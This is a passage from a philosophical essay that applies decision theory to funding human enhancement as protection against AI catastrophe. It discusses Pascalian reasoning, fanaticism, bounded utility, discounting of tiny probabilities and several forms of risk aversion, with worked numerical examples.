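Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, philosophers who defend giving great weight to the long-term future, limit their claim to society as a whole. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, they note that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a 1 in a million risk of death, and that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They think that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe from AI. A $10,000 donor's proportional share of that chance is 1 in 10 billion, the figure that Lewis gave as reasonably Pascalian. But the donor and society spend the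 same amount per life saved in expectation, which is $12,500 if eight billion lives are at stake. Someone who rejects the donation but approves the $1 billion has to explain why splitting the same spending among 100,000 donors makes it unreasonable. Kosonen's thesis sets out justifications for judging probabilities collectively in this way, and problems with doing so.

Voting may also seem different because a voter gives up less. Voting takes an hour, and the voter goes back to ordinary life whatever the result. A researcher who spends forty years on reprogenetics for a 1 in 113,000 chance gives up far more, though she may also help parents avoid disease in their children, a benefit that does not depend on AGI.

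### Numbers without evidence behind them

Larger probabilities would not satisfy some critics who call AI risk Pascalian, because they object to where the numbers come from. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen imagines a world where people pay anyone who claims to be an alien in need of vast resources, and con artists soon take everything. He recommends telling such a claimant that you are willing in principle to help, but must save the money for a real alien and want some evidence first. He then turns to people who say that AI will inevitably bring catastrophe.

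Thorstad objects to what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone makes a strong claim without much evidence, gives it a modest-looking probability such as 1 per cent, and relies on the size of the stakes to make the argument work. One such claim is that the risk of human extinction is very high now, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million or a billion years. He replies with invented scenarios, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, to which he would give a probability below 10^-100. There are countless such scenarios and they cannot all be true together, so most of them must have very low probabilities. He thinks anyone who gives one of them 1 per cent has to argue for it.

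The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answered that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He says Thorstad treats his own starting opinions as the default and asks everyone else for proof. Chappell also points out that people insure their homes against fire without thinking a fire is likely, and that refusing to give a probability usually amounts to giving zero.

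The enhancement argument avoids the worst of this if we count only people alive when AGI arrives, because it then doesn't depend on any claim about the next billion years. Researchers and forecasters have at least answered surveys on Default and the date of AGI, and geneticists can test much of Method. There is almost no evidence for Effect, so the 30 per cent for it in the first table is the easiest number to dispute. The earlier invented example put Effect at 0.9 per cent if alignment is nearly impossible. With that value and a 5 per cent hazard, someone with a 1 per cent chance of causing the speed-up would have a 1 in 3.8 million chance of averting a catastrophe.

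Without evidence about Effect, we also can't tell whether enhancement helps at all, which makes Thorstad's carols a serious objection. An advocate can say that enhanced people have a 30 per cent chance of saving a doomed future, but a critic with no less evidence can say that they have a 10 per cent chance of ruining a safe one. If the baseline risk is 25 per cent, the two effects cancel, because each changes the outcome in 7.5 of every 100 futures. Higher stakes don't settle this, because they increase the expected benefit and the expected harm equally. Advocates have to argue that enhancement is more likely to avert a catastrophe than to cause one, as Benson-Tilsen tries to do.

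Estimates like these also tend to be too high because of the optimizer's curse, which Brennan describes. Suppose that ten projects each have a true chance of 1 in a million, and a donor estimates each chance with errors of up to tenfold in either direction. She will pick the project with the highest estimate, which is probably several times too high. The more speculative the projects, the larger the errors and the greater the overestimate. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that there are sometimes good epistemic reasons like this one for treating very low probabilities as zero.

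Against an argument with very high stakes, Thorstad prefers to collect several objections that each cut the expected value by a factor of ten or a hundred. He does not expect a single objection to defeat it. If the enhancement estimate is ten times too high for Effect, ten times too high for Credit, and ten times too high because of the harm it leaves out, it is a thousand times too high overall. For someone with a 1 per cent chance of causing the speed-up, the expected lives would then fall from 71,000 to 71 at a 5 per cent hazard, and from 190 to about 0.2 at a 20 per cent hazard.

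## What do bounded utility and ignoring tiny probabilities imply?

The figures for expected lives saved depend on the assumptions that saving eight billion people is eight billion times as good as saving one, and that a chance counts in proportion to its size, however small. Bounded utility rejects the first by limiting how good any outcome can be, and probability discounting rejects the second by treating very small chances as zero.

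### Why expected value leads to fanaticism

In this debate, "fanaticism" is the technical term for the view that any sure good is worth giving up for any chance, however tiny, of a large enough good. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on value has to accept it. Suppose she can either save a million people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a larger number. The gamble has the higher expected value if the larger number is more than a million trillion. For any sure good and any probability above zero, dividing the value of the sure good by the probability gives the value that the prize must exceed.

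*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to refuse gambles on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. In its example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9 per cent, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, so you almost certainly die that night.

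Each trade looked like a bargain, but the whole series looks mad. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** a minute chance of a huge gain can beat any sure thing. This is almost the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** at some point no increase in the prize, however vast, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
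- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a ranking is not timid, there is always a better gamble with a slightly lower probability of winning, and repeating the step brings that probability arbitrarily close to zero. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure thing. Anyone who wants to stop trading with the devil therefore has to say at which trade, and after 693 trades the chance of winning is still about 50 per cent.

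The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues for fanaticism from a different direction. Kosonen sets out a closely related argument, which is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose you can create one happy life for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of creating 101. On a distant planet that you cannot affect, there is a 1 per cent chance of no happy lives and a 0.99 per cent chance of each number from 1 to 100. Your gamble happens to pay out in exactly the case where the planet gets none. The totals for both places are then:

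| Total happy lives | 1 | Each number from 2 to 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take the sure life | 1% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| You take the gamble | 0.99% | 0.99% | 1% |

The gamble replaces a 0.01 per cent chance of a total of 1 life with the same chance of a total of 101 and changes nothing else, so it must be better overall. If events on the distant planet are irrelevant to your choice, the gamble must also be better without the planet. The argument works for any probability. With a chance of one in a million, a prize of a million and one lives is enough.

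Wilkinson's own version uses uncertainty about something unrelated to the gamble, such as how well people lived in ancient India. Russell (2021) calls it the Indology argument in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. With enough uncertainty of the right shape, the long shot plus the unknown history is better than the sure thing plus the unknown history. Someone who still rejects fanaticism must either let facts about ancient India decide what she should do today, or prefer the long shot while knowing that she would prefer the sure thing whatever she learned about India.

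Fanatics also have problems, which Kosonen illustrates with the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and creates 2 happy lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), so the total is infinite. Every result is finite, so a fanatic prefers the unplayed game to any result it can produce. Suppose she owns a slightly better game, with one extra life in every result. Once it has been played, she will pay $100 to swap the result, whatever it is, for the ordinary game, unplayed. She can foresee this, so she pays $50 in advance to prevent the offer, although she could have kept her better game for free by refusing the swap.

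### A ceiling on value

Bounded utility is a form of timidity. A simple curve with a ceiling is

U(N) = N / (1 + N/C)

Here N is the number of lives saved, C is the ceiling, and U(N) is how much the rescue counts. With a ceiling of one billion, small rescues count at almost full value, and each additional life adds less as the rescue grows.

| Lives saved | Counts as |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
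| 100 million | 91 million |
| 1 billion | 500 million |
| 8 billion | 889 million |
| 100 billion | 990 million |
| 10^16 | just under 1 billion |

The usual defence of expected utility gives some support to a ceiling on utility. It is a proof that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions, such as transitivity, acts as if she were maximising expected utility. Kosonen points out that the standard versions of this proof require utility to be bounded.

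The case for enhancement can be made by counting only the eight billion people now alive. At a 5 per cent yearly hazard, the five-year speed-up has a 1 in 1,130 chance of averting catastrophe, which saves about 7 million lives in expectation. If utility is bounded with a ceiling of one billion lives, that figure falls to about 790,000. The expected lives saved for one person at a 20 per cent hazard fall from 190 to 21.

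Those numbers are still large, but money spent on enhancement is money not spent on something else. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 of bed nets could save a life from malaria. Suppose, as before, that the five-year speed-up costs a billion dollars. The cost of each life, or its equivalent under a ceiling, would be:

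| Yearly hazard | Chance of averting catastrophe | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 billion | Ceiling of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 in 730 | $90 | $820 | $7,400 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,130 | $140 | $1,270 | $11,400 |
| 10% | 1 in 6,100 | $760 | $6,900 | $62,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 420,000 | $52,500 | $470,000 | $4.3 million |

Without a ceiling, enhancement is far more cost-effective than bed nets at a 5 per cent hazard, but ten times less cost-effective at 20 per cent. With a ceiling of one billion, it is still more cost-effective than bed nets at 5 per cent, but less cost-effective at 10. With a ceiling of 100 million, bed nets are more cost-effective in every row. A donor with a low ceiling can therefore turn enhancement down without calling it Pascalian, because bed nets do more good for the money. Counting the harm that enhancement might do would raise all these costs.

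Future generations also matter much less under a ceiling. Bostrom describes a cautious scenario in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, making 10^16 lives. Without a ceiling, adding those lives makes the rescue 1.25 million times as valuable, and the cost in the bottom row drops from $52,500 to about 4 cents. With a ceiling of one billion, adding them increases the rescue's value by only an eighth.

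A ceiling on utility has some strange implications for large numbers. On this curve, saving 100 billion people for certain is better than a 99 per cent chance of saving any number at all. Kosonen describes a coin toss in which heads creates a large number of happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. If the value of those lives is already near the ceiling, it can be wrong to create vastly more of them on heads when doing so would mean two headaches on tails instead of one.

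The result also depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the total value of the world, including the past, happy lives add much less when history has gone well than when it has gone badly. Kosonen shows that a small chance of a mediocre result could then be better than a large chance of a great one, provided the mediocre result comes only if the past was mediocre. The curve above avoids this by measuring gains from the present, but then the total depends on how we group them. Rescuing two billion people at once counts as 667 million, while rescuing them in two separate groups of a billion counts as 500 million each time.

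### How much the future adds

Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion about future generations without any ceiling. His model in *High risk, low reward* gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

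Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains f × v, whatever the risk was. A high risk leaves more to remove, but it also means that humanity probably won't last long afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century. If the cut is a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Each point is worth a hundred times as much at a risk of 0.2 per cent as at 20 per cent.

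In this model, averting a catastrophe that would otherwise be certain this century is worth v/r, which is the value of five centuries if the risk r is 20 per cent. If a century holds ten billion lives, that is 50 billion lives, far fewer than 10^16. With a 20 per cent yearly hazard for AGI, the speed-up would then cost about $8,400 per life, still more than bed nets.

Advocates can answer that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, and agrees that reducing the risk could be enormously valuable if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period and 0.1 per cent afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. He compares this to someone who has a 20 per cent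 chance of dying on each day of this weekend and should spend heavily on staying alive. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year is almost certain to die whatever she does.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the period of danger to be short, and doubts them all: growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space. But he sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single system able to manage every other risk. Many advocates of enhancement hope an aligned superintelligence would do roughly that. His argument is therefore strongest against people who think later centuries would be about as dangerous as this one even if alignment were solved.

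His other paper criticises how people count future lives. Bostrom reasoned that cutting the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, because 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8. Thorstad replies that all those future people will live only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. For even a 1 in 100 million chance of that, the risk must stay below about two in a million per century, which nobody alive today can ensure. That is about 100,000 times lower than the pessimists' figure for this century.

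People may also choose to have fewer children. Thorstad cites a projection in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Those alive now would then be about a quarter of everyone with a stake in avoiding extinction. He accepts that such projections could be wrong, and he leaves out digital minds. If the projection is right, counting only the living understates the stakes by a factor of about four rather than a million. At a 5 per cent hazard, present lives alone justify the speed-up, so Thorstad's arguments do little to weaken the case. They matter to someone who expects AGI soon and relies on the value of future generations to outweigh the poor odds.

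### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game, thought that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen calls the simplest modern version naive discounting. A decision maker chooses a threshold, assumes that no outcome with a probability below it will happen, and maximises expected utility over the remaining outcomes. With a threshold of one in a million, she would apparently ignore a 1 in 42 million chance that her donation saves humanity.

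Whether she ignores it depends on how she groups outcomes. "Humanity survives because of this donation" has a probability of 1 in 42 million. "Humanity survives" might have a probability of 75 per cent, which the donation raises slightly. If she treats all futures in which humanity survives as a single outcome, nothing falls below her threshold and the donation counts in full.

Ignoring tiny probabilities causes worse trouble when outcomes are described more finely. Extinction in a pandemic between one and two o'clock on 4 January 2055 is extremely unlikely, as is extinction in any other hour. Someone could therefore ignore the risk in every hour, even if the total risk is high. Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same whenever they are equally good. But each extra second of human history might add a little value, so perhaps no two futures are equally good.

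Naive discounting also makes a free lottery ticket with a minute chance of a prize no better than no ticket. Letting tiny chances break ties fixes this case but not others. Suppose the threshold is 3 per cent. Ticket A gives a 50 per cent chance of $10 and a 1 per cent chance of $100. Ticket B is the same, except that in one case out of a hundred it pays $100 where A pays $10. B never pays less than A, but both chances of $100 are below the threshold. If the decision maker ignores them and rescales the remaining probabilities, A is worth 50/99 of $10, or $5.05, and B is worth 49/98 of $10, or $5, so she picks A.

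Tail discounting avoids this mistake. The decision maker ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, ignores a small slice of probability at each end, and calculates the expected utility of the rest. Suppose catastrophe has a 25 per cent chance and survival a 75 per cent chance, and she ignores the worst and best 0.1 per cent. Most of the probability of each outcome remains, so a donation that moves 1 in 42 million from catastrophe to survival counts at full value, however far that shift is below the threshold. A high baseline risk does answer the charge of Pascalian reasoning under this rule. But the rule also clears the stranger's claim in Thornley's story that a wallet will change God's coin toss between heaven and hell, because heaven and hell each have a 50 per cent chance.

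People who call a donation Pascalian usually mean something closer to what Kosonen calls state discounting. They divide the possibilities into those where catastrophe happens whatever the donor does, those where it never happens, and those where her donation decides the outcome. If the last group has a tiny probability, they ignore it. This rule has other defects, since some versions lead to circular preferences and others to preferring an option that is worse in some cases and better in none.

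Probability discounting also makes people vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what she could have had free. Suppose a woman ignores losses with a probability below 2 per cent. She holds a ticket that pays $1 in 98 per cent of cases. In the other 2 per cent, a coin toss decides whether she wins $1 or loses $1 million. She ignores the loss because its probability is only 1 per cent, so she prefers this ticket to one that pays $1 in 98 per cent of cases and nothing otherwise.

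A trader then tells her that if the 2 per cent case comes up, he will let her skip the toss and leave with nothing. She knows she would accept, because the chance of losing $1 million would then be 50 per cent. But accepting would turn her ticket into the one she ranks lower. So she pays him a small fee now never to make the offer, although she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing the offer when it came. Kosonen shows that people who use tail discounting can be exploited in the same kind of way.

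### Three objections to longtermism

Longtermism is the view that the most important effects of our actions are usually those on the far future. Kosonen argues in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, that probability discounting does not undermine this view, although it seems to. She answers three objections.

One objection is that the risks of extinction are too small to count. She replies that many estimates for the next hundred years are above any reasonable threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the total risk at one in six. Under tail discounting, even an unlikely extinction would count if better and worse futures are both likely enough. She thinks a future with more suffering than happiness could be worse than extinction.

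Another is that the future is too small to matter once people ignore unlikely possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds. According to *Summary*, an online digest of her paper on the subject, a gift of $10,000 saves 2.5 lives if it goes to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, or cuts the chance of extinction from AI by 1 in 10 billion if it goes to AI safety. The gift to AI safety does better if more than 25 billion people are still to be born. She estimates that, with a population of 11 billion, humanity would have to last only about 265 years to reach that number. But 25 billion is the middle of the range in the fertility projection that Thorstad cites, so if birth rates stay low, the two gifts are about equally good.

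The last objection, which Kosonen considers the strongest, is that one person's chance of making a difference is too small. In her reply, an asteroid will hit Earth unless one of 10,000 defence systems stops it, and each system has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. If every operator ignores chances below 1 in 1,000, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although firing all the systems would have had an over 99 per cent chance of stopping it. She concludes that state discounters must either consider the group's chance, which for preventing extinction is large enough to count, or accept a rule that fails badly in cases like this.

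A commenter on the digest asks why anyone should care about the group's chance, since no one person can choose what the group does. Kosonen's answer is also weaker for enhancement than for asteroid defence, because even the group's chance may be below the threshold at which a donor ignores probabilities.

### A chain of four steps

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold causes particular trouble when success depends on several steps. Suppose governments must agree to a halt, a method of strong enhancement must work, the enhanced adults must arrive in time, and they must solve alignment. If each step has a 15 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all four is 0.15⁴, or about 1 in 1,975. A donor who ignores any chance below 1 in 1,000 of making a difference would therefore give nothing.

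If governments then agree to a halt, the chance that the other three steps succeed is 0.15³, or 1 in 296. This is above her threshold, so she can no longer ignore it. With eight billion lives at stake, she now values the project at 27 million lives in expectation, up from zero.

Good news should raise her estimate, but she knew beforehand that there was a 15 per cent chance of it. Without a threshold, the project's value today is the average of the values she might give it later: 0.15 × 27 million + 0.85 × 0, or about 4 million lives. With the threshold, she values it at zero today, even though she expects to value it at about 4 million lives on average once she hears the news.

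This can cost her money. Suppose she will want to give £10,000 if the halt happens. Today she sees that as a 15 per cent chance of wasting £10,000, so she should be willing to pay up to £1,500 for a contract that stops her from giving. If she waits instead, the delay may ruin the project.

Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 has to apply that threshold to the product of the steps, not to each step separately. If she applied it to each step, she would never ignore any part of this chain, because each step has a 15 per cent chance. But she would never ignore a chain of ten such steps either, although its chance is about 1 in 170 million. Any tiny probability could pass the threshold if it were split into enough steps. For example, 25 heads in a row has a chance of about 1 in 34 million, but each toss has a 50 per cent chance. Applying the threshold to the product means that the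 number she compares with it changes every time a step succeeds.

Kosonen describes how Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who defend ignoring tiny probabilities, reply to a related problem about choices over time. They say that people should judge relevantly similar choices together. This works well for Lewis's pedestrian, whose small daily risks add up, but the four steps belong to one project and all have to succeed. Judging them together gives 1 in 1,975 again, and the donor still has to decide what to do when the first step has succeeded.

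She could make a plan at the start and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. That would keep her consistent, but after the halt she would be ignoring a 1 in 296 chance even though such chances count under her own rule. A stranger with the same threshold who heard of the project only after the halt would support it, although she and the stranger would agree on every fact. Making the threshold vague, as some philosophers suggest, removes the sudden jump at 1 in 1,000. But her valuation would still rise faster than the probability, so she could still expect to regret her first decision.

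Smith is more flexible, because he thinks people may ignore tiny probabilities but do not have to. The donor could then support the project from the beginning, since she can see that she would want to support it later. But if she uses that freedom whenever the threshold causes trouble, her decisions will mostly depend on how much good she expects the project to do rather than on the threshold.

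## How do risk-averse rules treat the case?

A donor who rejects enhancement as too risky might fear a catastrophe, dislike paying for something that will probably achieve nothing, or dislike not knowing the odds. People call all three attitudes risk aversion, but they lead to different decisions. Fear of the worst outcomes makes enhancement more attractive to anyone who thinks humanity will probably survive. Dislike of spending money that will probably achieve nothing, which philosophers call difference-making risk aversion, makes it far less attractive. Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities, can count for or against it.

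### Fear of the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, lets a decision maker give extra weight to the worse outcomes. A ceiling on utility changes how much an outcome counts, whereas Buchak's rule changes how much a probability counts. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best,

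REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂)

The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk and rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50 per cent chance of an improvement counts as 25 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance counts as 1 per cent.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has a 50 per cent chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. Expected utility favours the gamble by 50 to 49. If she weights probabilities by r(p) = p², the gamble is worth only 0.25 × 100 = 25, so she takes the certain 49, which seems reasonable.

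For AI, let survival have a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0. The formula then reduces to r(chance of survival). With r(p) = p², a 75 per cent chance of survival counts as 0.5625. If a project raises the chance by a small amount d, the new value is

(0.75 + d)² = 0.5625 + 1.5d + d²

The last term is negligible when d is small, so the improvement counts as about 1.5d, 50 per cent more than in an expected value calculation. At a 5 per cent yearly hazard, the five-year speed-up has a 1 in 1,130 chance of averting catastrophe, which counts as about 1 in 750 under the risk-averse rule.

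More generally, a small increase in the chance of survival, p, counts as 2p times its size, so it counts as less than its size when p is below 50 per cent. Risk-averse people give little weight to unlikely good outcomes, and survival is one of these for someone who expects catastrophe. Someone who expects humanity to survive instead sees catastrophe as the bad outcome to insure against. The next table also accounts for the fact that enhancement is more likely to avert a catastrophe when a catastrophe is more likely.

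| Chance that AGI brings catastrophe | Chance that the speed-up averts it | What that chance counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 25% | 1 in 1,130 | 1 in 750 |
| 50% | 1 in 565 | 1 in 565 |
| 75% | 1 in 380 | 1 in 750 |
| 90% | 1 in 310 | 1 in 1,600 |

Under expected value, someone who thinks catastrophe is 90 per cent likely has nine times as much reason to support the speed-up as someone who thinks it is 10 per cent likely, but under this rule they have equal reason. Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore gives his proposal less support if he is risk-averse in Buchak's sense.

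A more cautious function would not change the middle of the table much. Mogensen (2022) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak thinks a reasonable person can care about the worse half of the possibilities up to about five times as much as the better half. With r(p) = p², the ratio is three. If the ratio were five, an improvement would count for about 1.6 times its size instead of 1.5 when the chance of survival is 75 per cent, and for 0.07 times its size instead of 0.2 when the chance is 10 per cent.

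The rule adjusts every small increase in humanity's chance of survival by the same factor, so the size of the donor doesn't matter here. A $10,000 gift with a 1 in 113 million chance of averting catastrophe counts as if that chance were 1 in 75 million.

### Reluctance to achieve nothing

If the same donor instead applies the same function to what her project achieves, 0 stands for making no difference and 1 for averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The 1 in 1,130 chance then counts as (1/1,130)², or about 1 in 1.3 million. That is about 1,700 times less than when she applied the function to the state of the world.

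With eight billion lives at stake, squaring the probability reduces the speed-up's value from 7 million lives to about 6,300. If the speed-up costs a billion dollars, that is $160,000 a life, compared with $5,000 for bed nets, whose effect is nearly certain. For the $10,000 donor, whose chance is 1 in 113 million, the same calculation gives about $16 billion a life. Dividing the billion dollars among 100,000 such donors makes each life 100,000 times as expensive under this rule, even though together they buy the same speed-up.

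Milder risk aversion would give a less extreme answer. In a choice between saving 10 people for certain and some chance of saving 1,000, someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble if the chance is above 1 per cent, while someone with r(p) = p² wants at least 10 per cent. When r is some other power of p, a funder who pays for the whole speed-up at a 5 per cent hazard should prefer it to bed nets if the lowest chance she would accept in that choice is 4.7 per cent or less. The $10,000 donor should switch to bed nets if her minimum is above about 2.1 per cent, as many people's would be.

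These figures ignore the possible harm from enhancement, which weighs most heavily under this attitude. Causing a catastrophe now has a value of −1, and the formula becomes

Value = r(chance of averting) − [1 − r(1 − chance of causing)]

With r(p) = p², difference-making risk aversion squares a small chance of averting a catastrophe but roughly doubles a small chance of causing one. In the earlier example, enhancement had a 5 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe and a 3 per cent chance of causing one, a net benefit of 2 percentage points. Someone who fears the worst outcomes and starts from a 75 per cent chance of survival counts this as a gain of 0.77² − 0.75², or about 3 points. Difference-making risk aversion instead gives 0.25 − 5.9, a loss of nearly 6 points. For the speed-up, even a 1 in 2.6 million chance of causing a catastrophe would be enough to make it worse than doing nothing.

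Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, from Rethink Priorities, applies several such rules to real and hypothetical charities. The hypothetical ones include two kinds of project for reducing catastrophic risks. The risky kind is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire, but does more good on average. The conservative kind has a smaller, more dependable effect. Each kind appears once with effects that last 100 to 1,000 years and once with effects that last 10,000 to 100,000 years. The scores below are powers of ten, so a 3 means at least 1,000 units of good for each $1,000, and −5 means a loss of more than 100,000 units. Units differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

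| Project | Expected value | Fear of the worst outcomes | Difference-making risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting | 5 | 4 | −5 |
| Conservative, long-lasting | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Risky, shorter-lasting | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| Conservative, shorter-lasting | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Malaria bed nets | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table shows moderate levels of aversion. Duffy found that even slight difference-making risk aversion made the risky projects worse than doing nothing, while the conservative ones were still better than nothing at a low level of it. Someone who would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3 per cent chance of saving 1,000 should not donate to any of the four. Duffy also tried a rule that weights harms by how bad they are instead of by their rank, and the risky projects were again worse than doing nothing. As she says, many of the inputs are guesses, so the exact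 scores mean little. But enhancement resembles the risky projects, since even its advocates are unsure whether it would lower the risk.

It is less clear that an altruist should feel this way about her own contribution. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hilary Greaves said that anyone who wants to be certain of making a difference should avoid work on preventing extinction, because a single contribution has a minuscule chance of deciding the outcome. She added that this is different from what people normally mean by risk aversion. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that the attitude conflicts with benevolence, since a benevolent person wants the world to be better regardless of who improves it.

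One of their examples involves a coin toss. If the agent does nothing, the world will have a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Suppose that option A adds 10 either way, and option B adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if the agent does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World after A | 20 | 10 |
| World after B | 10 | 22 |

A and B each give a 50 per cent chance of a world worth 10. The other possible outcome is a world worth 20 under A and 22 under B, so B is better for the world. But an agent who applies r(p) = p² to her own contribution values A at 10 and B at 0.25 × 22 = 5.5. She picks A because under B she might contribute nothing.

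Groups can go wrong in the same way. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both men choose them, exactly one succeeds. Each man wants to avoid saving nobody, so both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do some harm, when the two risky projects would have saved just as many without the harm.

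This example applies less strongly to enhancement, because its backers cannot cancel out one another's risks. Even if everybody contributed, they would most likely achieve nothing. The coin example still applies fully, since it involves only one person. A donor who rejects enhancement because she will probably achieve nothing is basing her choice partly on her own role.

Greaves and her colleagues suggest that people with this attitude may want their own lives to be meaningful. They consider this different from benevolence, but do not call it wrong. They also describe Jon, who hopes a landslide is severe because he would then rescue six people instead of two. A wish for meaning may be a good enough reason for a scientist deciding how to spend forty years of her life, but it is a poor reason for a government choosing its precautions against AI.

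The online essay *Better difference-making views* considers ways to repair the attitude, such as no longer treating inaction as the default. Most of the repaired versions could favour risky bets on the long-term future even more strongly than expected value does, so they would not help someone who wants to turn enhancement down.

### Could risk aversion favour extinction?

So far survival has counted as a single good outcome. But humanity could survive for a very long time in misery, and a person who fears the worst outcomes should fear that more than extinction. Pettigrew uses this possibility to argue against longtermists, who generally want to reduce the risk of extinction. He considers four futures:

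| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The value of 10^19 comes from ten billion people living very happily for a billion years. Pettigrew supposes that a donation could lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and that the other three futures would divide that probability among them in proportion to their present chances. The happy future gains a hundred times as much probability as the miserable one, so the donation has an enormous expected value.

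The function r(p) = p^1.5 represents a milder aversion to risk than p². The happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 1 in 32 million. The miserable future is the worst outcome, so its weight is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5, or about 1 in 6.7 million. Misery therefore has nearly five times the weight of happiness, although happiness is a hundred times more likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so it looks harmful on balance. Pettigrew calculates that a person with this attitude should prefer a donation that makes extinction more likely. In Sheila's situation, the same person would prefer a guaranteed 36 species to a 50 per cent chance of 100, which does not seem extreme.

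He found that the result held for any prior probability of extinction. It fails if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, or if the donation also makes the surviving futures better. He doesn't urge anyone to act on the result. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermists' moral assumptions, but is agnostic himself.

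An earlier version, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022), adds that attempts to secure a good future can also make a terrible one more likely. Research on AI safety, for example, might give malicious people a blueprint. The same worry applies to enhancement, which could produce exceptionally able people with bad intentions.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that extinction is a poor way to prevent misery. Someone who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making good futures more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. The realistic means would cause suffering and could leave the survivors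 in a worse world. One of their examples is hastening advanced AI, which might take control from humanity without killing it.

Their last example matters here because an AI catastrophe includes the permanent loss of human control, and some futures without that control could be long and miserable. If misery is at least as common after an AI catastrophe as when people keep control, averting the catastrophe does not make misery more likely. Pettigrew's argument then gives a risk-averse person no reason to oppose enhancement. It should persuade only someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would almost always kill people quickly, while people who stayed in control might well create a lasting dystopia.

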